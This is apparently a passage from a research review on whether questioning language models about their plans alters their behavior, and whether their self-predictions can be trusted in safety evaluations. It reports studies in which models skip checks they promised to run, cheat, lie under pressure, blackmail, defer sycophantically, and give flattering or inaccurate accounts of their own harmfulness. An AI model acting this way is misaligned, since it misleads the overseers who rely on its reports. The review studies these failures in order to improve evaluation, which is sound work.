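Suppose an agent skips a required check in 80% of runs when nobody asks about it. When a researcher asks beforehand, the agent always promises to do the check but still skips it in 50% of runs. Asking has reduced violations by 30 percentage points, even though the agent broke half its promises, which viewed alone looks like strong evidence that they mean nothing.

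The rate of broken promises measures only consistency, which doesn't determine the size or even the direction of the effect of asking.

The games with six options have a further problem, because Shi and colleagues count any departure from the announcement as a broken promise. A model that announces five tokens and contributes four therefore counts the same as one that announces five and contributes none. But if the model that contributed four would have contributed nothing without the announcement, then the announcement had a large effect on what it did.

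The pledge experiment also had no comparison runs in which the model wasn't asked, so it doesn't show whether asking changed behavior either. For the model that broke the policy in 6.2% of runs, asking prevented more than half of the violations if the rate without asking would have been 15%, but about doubled them if it would have been 3%. The prompts also stated the rules, and half of them told the agent to comply, so compliance could plausibly have been high without any pledge.

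The missing comparisons would be easy to set up, but they would need a lot of runs. In the games with assigned promises, researchers could delete the line that tells the model what it announced. In the pledge experiment, they could start with the workplace scenario. Kang and colleagues used 480 runs per model in each condition. With violations this rare, comparing two conditions of that size would reliably detect only changes of about 4 or 5 percentage points or more. Researchers would probably need more runs than this suggests, because those 480 runs repeat the same 96 test items five times.

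## Whether a model's self-predictions are evidence about its behavior

A model's answer about its plans could predict its behavior without influencing it. If the model makes a prediction in one session and acts in another, where it can't see the prediction, an accurate prediction would be evidence of how it behaves when nobody asks.

A model can predict its own behavior accurately without knowing anything about itself. Anyone familiar with chatbots could guess that one will help with a recipe and refuse to help build a bomb. Researchers therefore compare a model's predictions with those of an outsider, such as a second model asked to predict the first one's behavior. If the outsider does equally well, the evaluator has learned only about chatbots in general and could have asked any of them.

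### Models trained to predict themselves

Much of the case for self-knowledge in models comes from *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024). The researchers showed a model a prompt and asked it to predict, without writing out any reasoning, one property of the response it would give. For example, they might ask for the second character of its continuation of "Near the summits of Mount". If the model would continue with "Fuji", the correct prediction is "u". They checked the prediction by running the prompt in a separate conversation.

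At first, the models predicted their own behavior about as well as someone who always guessed the most common answer. Binder and colleagues then fine-tuned them (trained them further) on 30,000 questions about their own behavior, with the correct answers. On kinds of prompts that weren't in the training set, the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-4o rose from 32.6% to 49.4%.

Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behavior correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, after training on the same facts about Llama, predicted Llama's behavior correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o predicted its own behavior correctly 49.4% of the time, compared with 36.6% for Llama's predictions of GPT-4o. Each model predicted itself better than the other model did, so the gap can't be due to one of them being better at prediction in general. More training examples didn't help much either, since GPT-4o's accuracy on Llama stopped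 improving after about 10,000.

In a second experiment, Binder and colleagues took the GPT-4o they had trained to predict its own behavior and fine-tuned it again, on 1,000 responses from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This training included no predictions, but it also changed how GPT-4o responded to other prompts. On prompts where its behavior had changed, its predictions matched the new behavior only 35.4% of the time, but they matched the old behavior even less often, 21.7% of the time. This is better evidence of self-knowledge than the first experiment, because a model that had only memorized facts about itself should have kept predicting its old behavior.

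Binder and colleagues suggest that the model simulates itself, working out the response it would give and then identifying the property it was asked about. That would explain why the training failed for long responses. When asked to predict, for example, the name of the main character in a story they would write, models did no better than always guessing the most common answer. Models' advantage over other models in predicting their own behavior also disappeared on a test of sycophancy. Llama predicted with 74.5% accuracy whether a challenge from the user would change its answer, while GPT-4o predicted the same thing about Llama with 76.5% accuracy.

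Other researchers have since argued that models are better at predicting models similar to themselves, and that a model's advantage in predicting itself is just the extreme case. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes this work, which found that models had no further advantage in predicting themselves after accounting for similarity. The objection matters a lot for whether models can introspect, but less for evaluators, who could use an accurate forecast wherever it came from.

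Models' explanations of their behavior also provide some evidence. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), a model's own explanations helped other models predict its behavior more than explanations by a different model that had given the same answer. This was true of every model family in the study. However, the model was explaining an answer it had already given, not forecasting an action.

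In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict how editing a prompt would change their own responses. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misdescribed code in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed two parameters. Training improved the models' predictions on new cases, including some from a different source of prompts. The researchers don't claim that the improvement involves introspection, and the models may simply have learned which edits tend to matter.

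### Models that describe themselves as harmful

In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) tested models without training them to predict anything. They took three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and fine-tuned one copy of each on wrong answers to trivia questions and another on insecure code. Such narrow training can make a model harmful in unrelated ways, which is called emergent misalignment. They then tried to reverse the damage by training on correct answers or secure code. This gave them 15 variants: three originals, six misaligned models and six retrained ones.

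The researchers measured harmfulness with 320 prompts meant to provoke responses such as insults and dangerous advice, keeping the worst of ten responses to each. They measured stated intentions by having the model choose between a harmless and a harmful option in hypothetical situations. They measured self-assessment by asking the model to judge whether it was good or evil, honest or dishonest, and so on.

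Across the 15 variants, measured harmfulness had a rank correlation of 0.90 with stated intentions and 0.79 with self-assessment, where 1 would mean that the two measures put the variants in the same order. Both correlations are strong, but the average scores, which run from 0 to 1, show a problem.

| Training | Measured harmfulness | Stated harmful intentions | Self-assessed harmfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
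| Wrong trivia answers | 0.71 | 0.92 | 0.62 |
| Then correct answers | 0.43 | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| Insecure code | 0.39 | 0.19 | 0.36 |
| Then secure code | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.23 |

After retraining on correct trivia answers, the models stated almost no harmful intentions, but their measured harmfulness was still 0.43. An evaluator who relied on their stated intentions would have thought the retraining had worked. It nearly worked for the full-sized model, whose harmfulness fell to 0.18, but not for the two smaller ones. A rank correlation can miss this gap between stated intentions and behavior because it ignores how large the differences are.

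The questions about intentions may also have tested harmfulness more than self-knowledge. A model that has learned to produce harmful text will probably pick the harmful option whether or not the question is about its intentions. Vaugrante and colleagues accept that their models may have learned to describe themselves as misaligned without examining themselves. The answers were still informative about these particular models, because they changed when training changed the models, whereas a description of chatbots in general would have stayed the same.

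### What happens when the question is about someone else

*Strangers to Themselves* makes the most thorough case against relying on self-predictions. Its nine evaluations cover demographic bias, factual knowledge, sycophancy, cheating for points on an exam, lying under pressure, misusing tools under pressure, breaking an airline's policies, handing its customers over to a human, and extreme acts such as blackmail. It tests nine models, three of them both with and without reasoning, which makes twelve entries in total.

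Each evaluation covers a range of situations, and the score reflects whether a model's predictions identify the riskier ones. In the sycophancy test, for example, the situations are academic subjects. The researchers measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer in each subject when the user objected, then correlated those rates with the rates the model had predicted. Llama 3.3 70B predicted a rate of 0% for every subject, so its predictions did not distinguish riskier subjects from safer ones.

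The table shows the average correlations.

| Information available | Whose prediction | Correlation with behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the situation | The model's, about itself | +0.04 |
| Description of the situation | The model's, about AI agents in general | +0.16 |
| The model's record in other situations | The model's, about itself | +0.19 |
| The model's record in other situations | Claude Sonnet 4's, about the model | +0.28 |
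| The exact test items | The model's, about itself | +0.24 |
| The exact test items | The model's, about AI agents in general | +0.28 |
| The exact test items | Other models', about themselves, averaged | +0.35 |
| Other models' measured behavior | None, just the average | +0.53 |

Models predicted better with more information, but not when asked specifically about themselves. With the exact items in view, a model did about as well when asked what "capable AI agents in general" would do, and the difference between +0.24 and +0.28 could easily be chance. Claude Sonnet 4 also predicted better from a model's record than the model itself did. Claude may just be a better forecaster, so six models also read one another's records. On average, they predicted no better from their own record than from another model's.

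The +0.35 for other models' answers is partly due to averaging, which cancels out some of the errors in individual predictions. A fairer test compares each model's predictions with its own behavior and, separately, with the behavior of each other model. The correlation was +0.27 for its own behavior and +0.25 for the others'. If the models had real self-knowledge, the gap should have been much larger.

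A null result would mean little if the models all behaved alike or if the measurements were too noisy. The researchers estimated the largest correlation that the noise would allow and dropped cases where a model's behavior was too unreliable or barely varied. They also estimated how much of the remaining variation was specific to each model. That share was only about 4% for factual knowledge, since models find the same subjects hard, but up to about 97% for the airline tests. So on at least some tasks, models differed a lot in ways that their self-predictions could have captured but didn't.

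Even here, there is weak evidence of self-knowledge. Predictions that models made with the exact items in view added a little information beyond other models' behavior (partial correlation +0.12). This may not reflect self-knowledge, because a model could have noticed something in the items that other models' average behavior didn't capture. Larger models described themselves no more accurately than smaller ones, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a modest improvement with size. Some of the most capable models never misbehaved on certain tests, which left nothing to predict, and the researchers couldn't tell whether those models had recognized that they were being tested.

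### The flattering answer

The one clear effect of asking a model about itself was to make the answer more favorable. On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models working from a description predicted rates about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. When they could see the exact items, the difference was 9 points. On factual knowledge, where a high score is good, the models predicted higher scores for themselves. The researchers added this comparison after seeing the results, so it is exploratory, but asking about agents in general removed much of the bias without reducing accuracy.

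Part of the reason seems to be that the two questions elicit different kinds of answer. When the researchers changed only the subject of the final question, from the model itself to a generic agent, the share of predictions of exactly zero fell from 72% to 49%. A model tends to state a policy, such as "I would not," when asked what it would do, but is more likely to estimate how often assistants give in when asked about a typical assistant.

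In Sherman's charity experiment, asking people to predict their behavior moved it partway towards the prediction. A model's answer of "I would not" is closer to a promise than to a forecast, and it could affect the model's behavior if it stayed in the context. *Strangers to Themselves* can't detect this effect because it compares predictions with behavior measured separately. Its appendix lists, as one of the method's assumptions, that asking for a prediction doesn't influence behavior.

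Questionnaire studies also find that models' self-descriptions predict their behavior poorly. Because earlier failures might have come from using questionnaires designed for people, Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, wrote questions about things chatbots do, such as adding unrequested disclaimers. The average correlation between the models' answers and human ratings of their behavior was 0.09.

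Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, asked 25 models whether they tend to recommend impulsive actions. All rated themselves in the lower half of the scale, but most recommended the impulsive option in more than 50% of the test scenarios. The comparison used only scenarios on which people were fairly divided, so the impulsive choice wasn't clearly bad advice.

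*The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) compared models' personality scores with their behavior on tasks such as a risky card game. Only about 24% of the associations tested were statistically significant, and barely half of those went in the direction that research on people would suggest. Broad personality traits may be the wrong thing to ask about. Some of the same researchers later asked about specific intentions, using questions based on psychology's Theory of Planned Behavior, and the answers matched behavior more closely.

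### Learning to predict a behavior also changes it

If models know little about themselves, training might teach them more. *Strangers to Themselves* tested this on four models, using yes-or-no questions from 151 categories of tests that Anthropic published. It measured how much more often a model endorsed a behavior when that required answering Yes than when it required answering No. A model that endorses a behavior 70% of the time in the first case and 50% in the second has a gap of 20 points. One model's gaps have little in common with another's, so general knowledge of chatbots doesn't help predict them.

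In training, each model saw a few example questions and learned to state how many times out of 100 it would answer Yes to questions like them. The correct number came from its own recorded answers. After training, the researchers measured the model's behavior again on categories it hadn't trained on.

| Model | Predicting its own gaps, before training | Predicting its own gaps, after training | Fit to its old gaps, after training | Change in the gaps themselves |
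|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | +0.46 | +0.93 | +0.74 | 27 points |
| Gemma-4-31B | +0.76 | +0.95 | +0.94 | 5 points |
| Qwen2.5-72B | +0.76 | +0.85 | +0.95 | 12 points |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | −0.17 | +0.72 | +0.71 | 4 points |

All four models became better at predicting their own behavior, but training also changed that behavior, by as much as 27 points in Llama's case. The researchers call this a fixed-point problem. Training a model on a record of its behavior changes the behavior and makes the record out of date, so the researchers would have to measure and train again until the record matched the behavior.

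They conclude that a trained model's self-predictions partly describe how it behaved before the training, and give Llama as the example. But their published correlations, as labelled, make Qwen the better example. Qwen's predictions matched its old behavior more closely than its new behavior, while the reverse was true of Llama, much as it had been of GPT-4o in Binder's experiment.

A model can also become easier to predict without learning anything about itself. After the same training, the correlation between Llama's predictions of its own demographic bias and its actual bias rose by 0.22. But the correlation between other models' average behavior and Llama's also rose, by 0.13, so more than half of the improvement may have come from Llama's behavior becoming more typical. For Gemma, this may account for 0.12 of an improvement of 0.41.

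This finding bears most directly on reactivity, because an attempt to improve the measurement changed the behavior being measured. However, the change came from updating the model's weights on many questions and their answers, not from asking once and leaving the answer in the context, so it isn't the kind of question-behavior effect found in people. Fine-tuning on almost anything can also shift a model's behavior. To find out whether learning to predict oneself has a distinct effect, researchers would need to compare it with the same amount of training on unrelated questions.

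Binder and colleagues noticed a small shift of this kind in 2024. To account for it, they trained the second model on the first model's behavior after the shift, so that its predictions weren't based on outdated data.

Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) instead tried to limit the shift in *Introspective Coupling*. They trained Qwen3-8B to say whether its response would change if part of the prompt, such as a hint, were removed. The correct answers always came from the model's behavior before training. In one version, they added a penalty that kept the model's behavior close to the original, though some drift remained.

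With the penalty, the model's explanations usually matched its current behavior, even though it had trained only on facts about its old behavior. When the old and current behavior called for different explanations, the model gave the one that fitted its current behavior 79% of the time for hints, 82% for moral judgments about people's stories and 63% for refusals. Without the penalty, its explanations fitted the old behavior better.

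Guo and colleagues also copied parts of the model's internal activations from one prompt to another. In the model trained with the penalty, copies that changed its answer to a hinted question tended to change its explanation in the same direction, with a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.53 without the penalty. This suggests that training with the penalty made the model's answers and explanations depend on much of the same internal processing. They think this happens when the training examples stay close enough to how the model currently behaves, although one of their tests, which varied the learning rate, counted against this hypothesis.

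### Why the two sides get different results

Training explains part of the disagreement. Binder's models were poor at predicting themselves until they were trained to do so on thousands of examples, and most of the evidence against self-prediction comes from models without such training. An evaluator who asks a newly released model what it would do is usually asking a model that hasn't had this training either. The 2024 results show that models could learn to make some useful self-predictions, but they are weak evidence that today's models already do.

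The studies on the two sides also test different kinds of self-prediction. *Strangers to Themselves* repeated Binder's training on newer models with similar success. Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy in predicting properties of its response to a single prompt rose from 45.8% to 73.6%. But the correlation between its descriptions of its general tendencies and its behavior barely changed, from +0.18 to +0.19. A possible reason is that a model computes its response to a particular prompt when it reads that prompt, so training only has to teach it to report something already there. But it doesn't compute at any one moment how often it lies or cheats across hundreds of situations. The researchers propose this explanation but haven't tested it. If it is right, predicting what an agent will do after dozens of steps should be especially hard, since the model hasn't yet read most of what it will be responding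 to.

The remaining difference is how much behavior varies between the models compared. Vaugrante and colleagues compared models that ranged from almost harmless to extremely harmful, so even crude self-descriptions could put them in roughly the right order. Contreras compared 25 ordinary chatbots, which differ much less, and found almost no relationship. *Strangers to Themselves* instead asked each model to distinguish between situations. A model could correctly report that it had become more harmful overall and still fail to predict which situations would lead it to behave harmfully.

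Larger models may do somewhat better, but the evidence is weak. Of the 12 models in Han and colleagues' study, only the largest Qwen model had personality scores that related to its behavior in the expected direction clearly more often than chance. One such result among 12 could be luck, and *Strangers to Themselves* found no clear improvement among the most capable models.

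## Whether the question, the written answer or a shared cause produces the match

Models are mostly poor at predicting their own behavior when asked in a separate session, but their answers and actions often agree within one conversation. That agreement could come from the question, the written answer or a shared cause, and each explanation implies different effects when a researcher edits the conversation.

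### Four ways to get a match

Suppose an agent says it will run a required check before a deadline, and then runs it. One explanation is that training gave the model a *stable disposition* to run such checks, which produced both the answer and the action. In that case, the agent would have run the check even if nobody had asked.

The question might instead have been a hint. An agent can learn from "Will you run the required check?" that the check exists, is required and matters to somebody. An agent that read the question without answering it might run the check just as often.

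The written answer might have worked as a commitment. The sentence "I'll run the check" is still in the context when the deadline arrives, and it may make the agent more likely to run the check. If so, an agent asked the same question, but with "I'll skip it" in its context, would skip the check more often.

Finally, the *extra text* might affect what the agent does, whatever the text is about. Any exchange before a task makes the context longer and may make the situation look more like a test. If the agent nearly always says it will run the check, and any interruption makes it more careful, then asking about its plans will make its actions match its answers more often. This can look like a kept promise, but a question about the weather would have made the agent run the check just as often.

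The table shows what each explanation predicts for the action when a researcher edits the part of the conversation before it.

| Explanation | Delete the answer, keep the question | Ask about something else | Insert filler instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable disposition | Action unchanged | Action unchanged | Action unchanged |
| Hint | Effect remains | Effect changes with the topic | Effect disappears |
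| Commitment | Effect disappears | Effect disappears | Effect disappears |
| Extra text | Most of the effect remains | Effect remains | Effect remains |

More than one of these explanations can be true at once. For example, a disposition might determine the answer, and the answer might then strengthen the disposition's influence on the action.

### Moving the questions to another session

A fourth edit is to move both the question and the answer into another conversation. The match should survive this only if a stable disposition produces it. Kocielnik and colleagues made this comparison with 11 models and four behaviors.

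The questions for each behavior covered two contrasting policies, which in the card game were a "loss-averse" strategy and a "gain-seeking" one. The model rated 13 statements about one of the policies, such as "I intend to follow a loss-averse strategy consistently", on a scale from 1 to 7, and replied with numbers only. It then played 20 rounds, choosing each time how many of 32 cards to turn over. Each extra card could add to its winnings but also raised the risk of a penalty that wiped them out.

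The sycophancy test presented moral dilemmas twice. The second time, the user suggested the opposite of the model's first answer, and the test counted how often the model switched. The honesty test asked factual questions and had the model rate its confidence in each answer twice. The implicit bias test had the model sort words such as "peace" and "violence" between groups such as "Black" and "White".

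Each model did each task under 27 combinations of settings for each policy, which gave 54 observations. The table shows the average correlation between what models said about a policy and how well their behavior fitted it. The correlations use stated intentions, except for honesty, where they use the model's attitude to the policy.

| Behavior | Same session | Separate sessions | Is the change clearly more than chance? |
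|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | +0.47 | −0.07 | Yes |
| Honesty | +0.67 | +0.53 | Yes |
| Card-game risk | +0.22 | +0.12 | No |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 | No |

A stable disposition can't explain the sycophancy result. When the questions moved to another session, the models' answers stayed fairly similar (a correlation of +0.59 between matched runs), but their behavior did not (−0.02). So the match between answers and behavior disappeared mainly because the models acted differently.

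This fits the researchers' view that models tend to adopt a policy they have to evaluate, though Kocielnik and colleagues stress that their correlations don't establish causes. The size of the sycophancy correlation also depends on which answers they used. They had expected felt pressure from others to matter most for sycophancy, but the same-session correlation between the two was only +0.19.

### What asking did to average behavior

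Correlations alone can't show that asking a model about its behavior changes that behavior, but the separate-session runs can serve as a control because the model acts in them with no questionnaire in its context. The study's appendices give averages for both same-session and separate-session runs. They also cover runs that began with a standard personality questionnaire, whose 44 items don't cover deferring to users or playing cards.

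| What came before the task | Switched to the user's answer | Cards turned over |
|---|---|---|
| No questions | 55% | 8.9 |
| Questions about independent judgment / a loss-averse strategy | 0% | 8.1 |
| Questions about deferring when uncertain / a gain-seeking strategy | 43% | 18.9 |
| Personality questionnaire | 17% | 13.2 |

These shifts are large. Questions about independent judgment eliminated switching, and questions about a gain-seeking strategy more than doubled the number of cards. Three models, Qwen3-235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1, reversed almost completely on the sycophancy test depending on whether the questionnaire was in their context.

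The hint account explains only part of the pattern. It predicts that asking models about deferring makes them defer more, but they deferred 43% of the time when asked and 55% when not asked. It also can't easily explain why a personality questionnaire cut the rate to 17%.

The pattern makes more sense as the sum of two effects. Answering any questionnaire about themselves seems to have made the models less deferential and more willing to take risks. The content of the questions then shifted their behavior in one direction or the other from that new baseline. Compared with the personality questionnaire, questions about independent judgment lowered switching by 17 points and questions about deferring raised it by 26. In the card game, questions about a loss-averse strategy lowered the number of cards by 5.1 and questions about a gain-seeking one raised it by 5.7.

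Dividing the effect this way assumes that the personality questionnaire is a neutral baseline, which it may not be. It includes items about being helpful and unselfish and about finding fault with others, and either idea could affect how a model responds to a user who disagrees. Kocielnik and colleagues think that any self-report brings traits and values into the context, where they influence what the model writes next. But 44 items on any subject might have had the same effect, and their study had no filler condition, such as 44 questions about geography, to test this.

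According to the study's main text, the questionnaire about policies gave no indication that a task would follow, but the wording in the appendix describes the task. Before rating any statements about sycophancy, models read that they would face moral dilemmas and that the user might suggest an answer. After reading this and then 13 statements about independent judgment, a model could easily infer what the test is about. Some of the fall to 0% may therefore come from the warning rather than from any question about the model's intentions.

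The other two behaviors changed less, or less clearly. Models sorted words just as stereotypically whatever came before the task. On the honesty task, they seemed to revise their confidence more after a questionnaire, but the size of the change is uncertain because the comparison combines two slightly different measures that the researchers had rescaled.

### Did the models follow the question or their own answer?

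In every one of these runs, the model both read the questions and wrote ratings, and either could have changed its behavior. One of the study's robustness checks gives some indirect evidence about which did.

For this check, Kocielnik and colleagues paired runs that had identical settings but used questions about opposite policies. For each pair, they calculated how much the model's stated intention and its behavior differed between the two runs. If the written ratings acted as commitments, behavior should have differed more in pairs where stated intentions differed more.

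For sycophancy, there was no sign of this. Across 297 pairs, the correlation between the two differences was −0.02 (95% interval −0.14 to 0.09). Behavior depended heavily on which policy the questions named, but not detectably on how strongly the model said it would follow that policy. This favors the explanation that the questions hinted at a policy over the explanation that the model committed itself to one by answering.

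In the card game, the correlation was +0.46, with an interval from 0.36 to 0.54. The written ratings may therefore have influenced how many cards the models turned over. But the pairs came from all 11 models, and some may be more responsive to wording than others. A more responsive model would change both its ratings and its play when the questions changed, even if its play didn't depend on its ratings.

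A row of numbers is also a weak commitment. Writing "6" beside a statement commits a model to less than writing "I will not change my answer because a user disagrees". Written answers can clearly matter in other settings. Armstrong changed models' later opinions by switching a single inserted Yes to No, and Chen and colleagues shifted models' preferences between actions by replacing ALLOW with BLOCK.

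### What survives when the sessions are separate

For honesty and implicit bias, most or all of the correlation between answers and behavior remained across sessions, as we would expect if the models had stable dispositions. Kocielnik and colleagues therefore suggest that training shaped both the answers and the behavior, but the way they scored behavior makes this conclusion less certain.

Each run's score measured how well the behavior fitted the policy named in the questions. A model that never defers to users gets a high score after questions about independent judgment and a low one after questions about deferring. In effect, the correlation tests whether a model gives higher ratings to the policy its behavior fits better. For every task except the card game, the results form two separate clusters, one for each policy, with little sign of a gradual relationship between ratings and scores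 within either cluster.

The correlation for implicit bias could stay strongly negative without any link between answers and behavior. Suppose a model always rates unbiased sorting above fast, intuitive sorting because it was trained to say so. Suppose it also always sorts words in a stereotyped way because it learned those associations from its training text. It will score badly on the policy it rates highly and well on the one it rates poorly, whether it does the rating and sorting in the same session or in separate ones.

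Kocielnik and colleagues prefer a different explanation, based on people who try hard to suppress a bias and end up showing more of it. But when they compared matched pairs of runs using the raw bias scores, they found a correlation of only +0.16. The models' sorting was at least very stable, so we can safely conclude that asking about bias did little to change it.

Honesty is the best candidate for a real disposition, though a few models account for most of the result. When the sessions were separate, the correlation was +0.97 for Llama 3.3 70B, +0.95 for Qwen3-235B and +0.86 for Claude Haiku 4.5, but 0.15 or less for seven of the others. The researchers call the honesty result provisional because the two honesty policies, reporting confidence accurately and keeping it stable, aren't opposites and were scored on different measures.

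The researchers also tried to create a shared cause. Each run began with one of 30 short character descriptions, such as a retired businessman or a former Olympic discus thrower, and the same description appeared in both sessions. If a stable identity were enough to make answers and actions agree, they should have agreed in these runs.

Character descriptions seem to influence what a model says about itself more reliably than what it does. The descriptions made the answers more consistent, raising the correlation between stated intentions in the two sessions from +0.53 to +0.67. But the correlation between answers and behavior in separate sessions rose only from −0.07 to +0.09 for sycophancy, and it fell from +0.53 to +0.38 for honesty. Nine of the 11 models had shown no positive match across sessions before, and none of those nine gained one.

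### A question that moves the model's internal state

The personality questionnaire raised the possibility that asking about almost anything changes how a model behaves. Martorell and Bianchi found something similar inside models. They tracked happiness, interest, focus and impulsiveness in eight models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. To build the activation probe for happiness, they had a model answer neutral questions twice, once instructed to be sad and once instructed to be happy. They used the difference between its average activations in the two cases as the direction to measure.

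A question about one of these states shifted the reading for that state by a median of 3.1 standard deviations compared with an ordinary message, and a question about the length of the last response shifted it just as far. Martorell and Bianchi tried six questions, including one about how the user seemed, and the median shift for each was between 2.8 and 3.1 standard deviations. On average, all six also moved each reading in the same direction, towards less happiness, less interest, less focus and more impulsiveness. If the content of the question caused the shift, a question about length shouldn't have lowered the happiness reading.

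The effect seems to come from the extra text, though probably not every kind of text would produce it. All six questions used the same template, which told the model to output only a number. The readings also varied only about a fifth as much after a rating question as after an ordinary message, as though the request had put very different conversations into nearly the same state. The cause may be the demand for a single digit. The study didn't include a question that invited a full sentence, which might have had a different effect.

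The ratings mostly reflected the state after the question. For happiness, a rise of one standard deviation in the reading went with a rise of 0.33 standard deviations in the rating when the researchers took the reading after the question, but only 0.11 when they took it before. In one model, they also pushed the activations along each direction at different points. Pushing only before the question barely changed the rating for three of the four states, while pushing from the question onwards had at least two thirds of the effect of pushing throughout.

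A model's answer about its plans may mainly reflect a state that the question created. This possibility is a problem for the idea that a stable state produces both the answer and the later action. The answer would then be weak evidence of the model's earlier state, which is the one that would have influenced its behavior if nobody had asked.

### Why a shifted activation isn't yet a changed action

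Martorell and Bianchi asked every question in a branch of the conversation that they then discarded, so the shift of 3.1 standard deviations doesn't show that asking strongly affects what models do. They took the reading at one token, just before the model wrote a digit. If the question had stayed in the conversation, the reading might have returned to normal by the next message.

Even a lasting shift might not affect the action, because a probe can pick up information in the activations that the model doesn't use for that choice. Pushing activations along the four directions changed the tone of the models' replies, which is some evidence that they do use this information. A second model, shown pairs of replies pushed in opposite ways, identified the intended one 63% to 97% of the time, depending on the model and the state. But a change in tone doesn't show that a model would decide differently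 about whether to follow a rule.

It is also hard to tell from the size of the shift how behavior will change. Even a large internal change may not alter a near-certain choice, while a tiny one may reverse a choice between nearly tied options. Measuring the shift in standard deviations of a probe reading doesn't show how close the options were.

According to Martorell and Bianchi, Hefan Zhang and colleagues found in 2026 that asking models to state their confidence alongside a multiple-choice answer barely changed the probabilities of the answers. This doesn't conflict with the large internal shifts, because the two studies measured different things in different settings. A direct test would include the rating question in some conversations, omit it from others and compare what the models did next.

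### Telling an agent to commit

Mehta and Datta (2026), in *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, included the filler condition that the questionnaire study lacked. They used Llama 3.1 70B as a research agent that answers questions by searching for and reading documents. At each step, the agent writes a thought, takes an action such as a search, and receives the result. They ran it ten times on each of 100 questions.

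After the same opening steps, the runs continued in three ways. Some carried on as usual. In others, a prompt told the agent to "commit to a specific reasoning strategy", state it in its next thought and follow it through. The rest received a filler prompt of about the same length, which told the agent to carry on as it normally would.

Mehta and Datta's main outcome was how much the ten runs on a question varied in number of steps, measured by the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the average). They also recorded how many of the runs followed different sequences of actions, how often the agent was right, and how similar its internal activations were across runs at the step after the prompt. A similarity of 1 would mean that the activations pointed in exactly the same direction.

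| Inserted text | Variation in length | Different action sequences | Correct answers | Similarity of activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.112 | 25.0% | 92.3% | 0.922 |
| Filler | 0.132 | 29.5% | 90.2% | 0.979 |
| Commitment prompt | 0.095 | 22.3% | 90.8% | 0.995 |

Variation was 28% lower with the commitment prompt than with the filler, a statistically significant difference. Extra text alone can't explain this result, so the content of the inserted text mattered. But variation was only 15% lower than with the ordinary agent, and that difference was no longer statistically significant after correction for three comparisons.

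The two percentages differ because the filler seems to have made the agent less consistent. More than half of the gap between the filler and the commitment prompt comes from the filler raising variation above its usual level, although that rise could be chance. The ordinary agent is the right comparison for learning what happens when someone inserts a commitment prompt, while the filler is the right one for learning whether the prompt's wording matters beyond its length.

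The filler wasn't entirely neutral either, because it told the agent to take the time it needed and that there was "no particular urgency". Those phrases might make some runs longer than others. A filler about the weather, for example, would be a cleaner control for length, though it might distract the agent in some other way.

The last column of the table shows why internal changes are a poor guide to behavior. Both the commitment prompt and the filler made the agent's activations more similar across runs. With the commitment prompt, its behavior also became more consistent, but with the filler it became, if anything, less consistent.

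The experiment can't separate the effect of stating a strategy from the effect of being told to keep to it. The prompt included both a request to state a strategy and the instruction "Do not change strategies or start over". An agent might follow that instruction equally well without stating anything. Mehta and Datta also measured only how much the runs differed from one another, not whether each run followed its stated strategy. Ten runs could differ because each followed a different stated strategy, or look alike because they all departed from their stated strategies in the same way.

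The prompt also did not make the agent better at its task. Its accuracy was about the same as with the filler and slightly lower than the ordinary agent's. Sticking to a plan helps only if the plan is good, and four questions that the ordinary agent consistently got wrong stayed consistently wrong with the prompt. Across all the questions, those where the prompt reduced variation most tended to lose a little accuracy (r = −0.32).

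The ordinary runs also revealed a shared cause unrelated to dispositions, which was the text the runs had retrieved. Runs that retrieved the same documents had similar activations and also behaved similarly. Similarity in activations had a correlation of −0.35 with variation in behavior, while overlap in the retrieved text had a stronger correlation of −0.63. After Mehta and Datta accounted for that overlap, the relationship between activations and behavior almost disappeared.

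The same could happen with a self-report question. If a document in the context says that the check is mandatory, the document may cause the agent both to say it will run the check and to run it. The match would disappear in a separate session without the document, even though neither the question nor the answer had any effect. To rule this out, a researcher has to keep everything else in the context the same when removing the question.

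### Which explanations remain for which behaviors

No single explanation fits all the behaviors. The table gives the one with the best support for each and the main reason for doubt.

| Behavior | Best-supported explanation | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Giving in to a user | Hint, plus a general effect of answering a questionnaire | The questions also described the test |
| Risk in the card game | The same, perhaps with some commitment | Some models may just respond more to wording |
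| Reporting confidence | Stable disposition, in a few models | The two policies had different scoring |
| Stereotyped sorting | Fixed habits that asking doesn't change | Answers and sorting may have separate causes |
| Yes-or-no opinions | Written answer | Experimenters inserted the answers |
| Preference for a forbidden action | Written answer | No runs without a verdict |
| Consistency of a research agent | Content of the prompt | The prompt was an instruction |

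Experiments that changed the model's answer support a commitment effect, and experiments that changed the question support the idea that the question acts as a hint. The two sets of experiments used different models and tasks, so they can't show which effect is larger. The hint explanation is clearly better supported only for giving in to a user, because the strength of the model's stated intention made no detectable difference there.

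Deleting the answer while keeping the question, the first edit in the table of predictions, would separate these explanations most cleanly, but none of these experiments included it. In the sycophancy test, a researcher could show the model the statements about independent judgment, replace its ratings with a neutral reply such as "Received", and then present the dilemmas. If switching stayed near 0%, reading the questions would be enough to produce the effect. If it rose back towards 55%, the effect would depend on the model's written ratings.

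## Whether self-report questions distort the safety evaluations that use them

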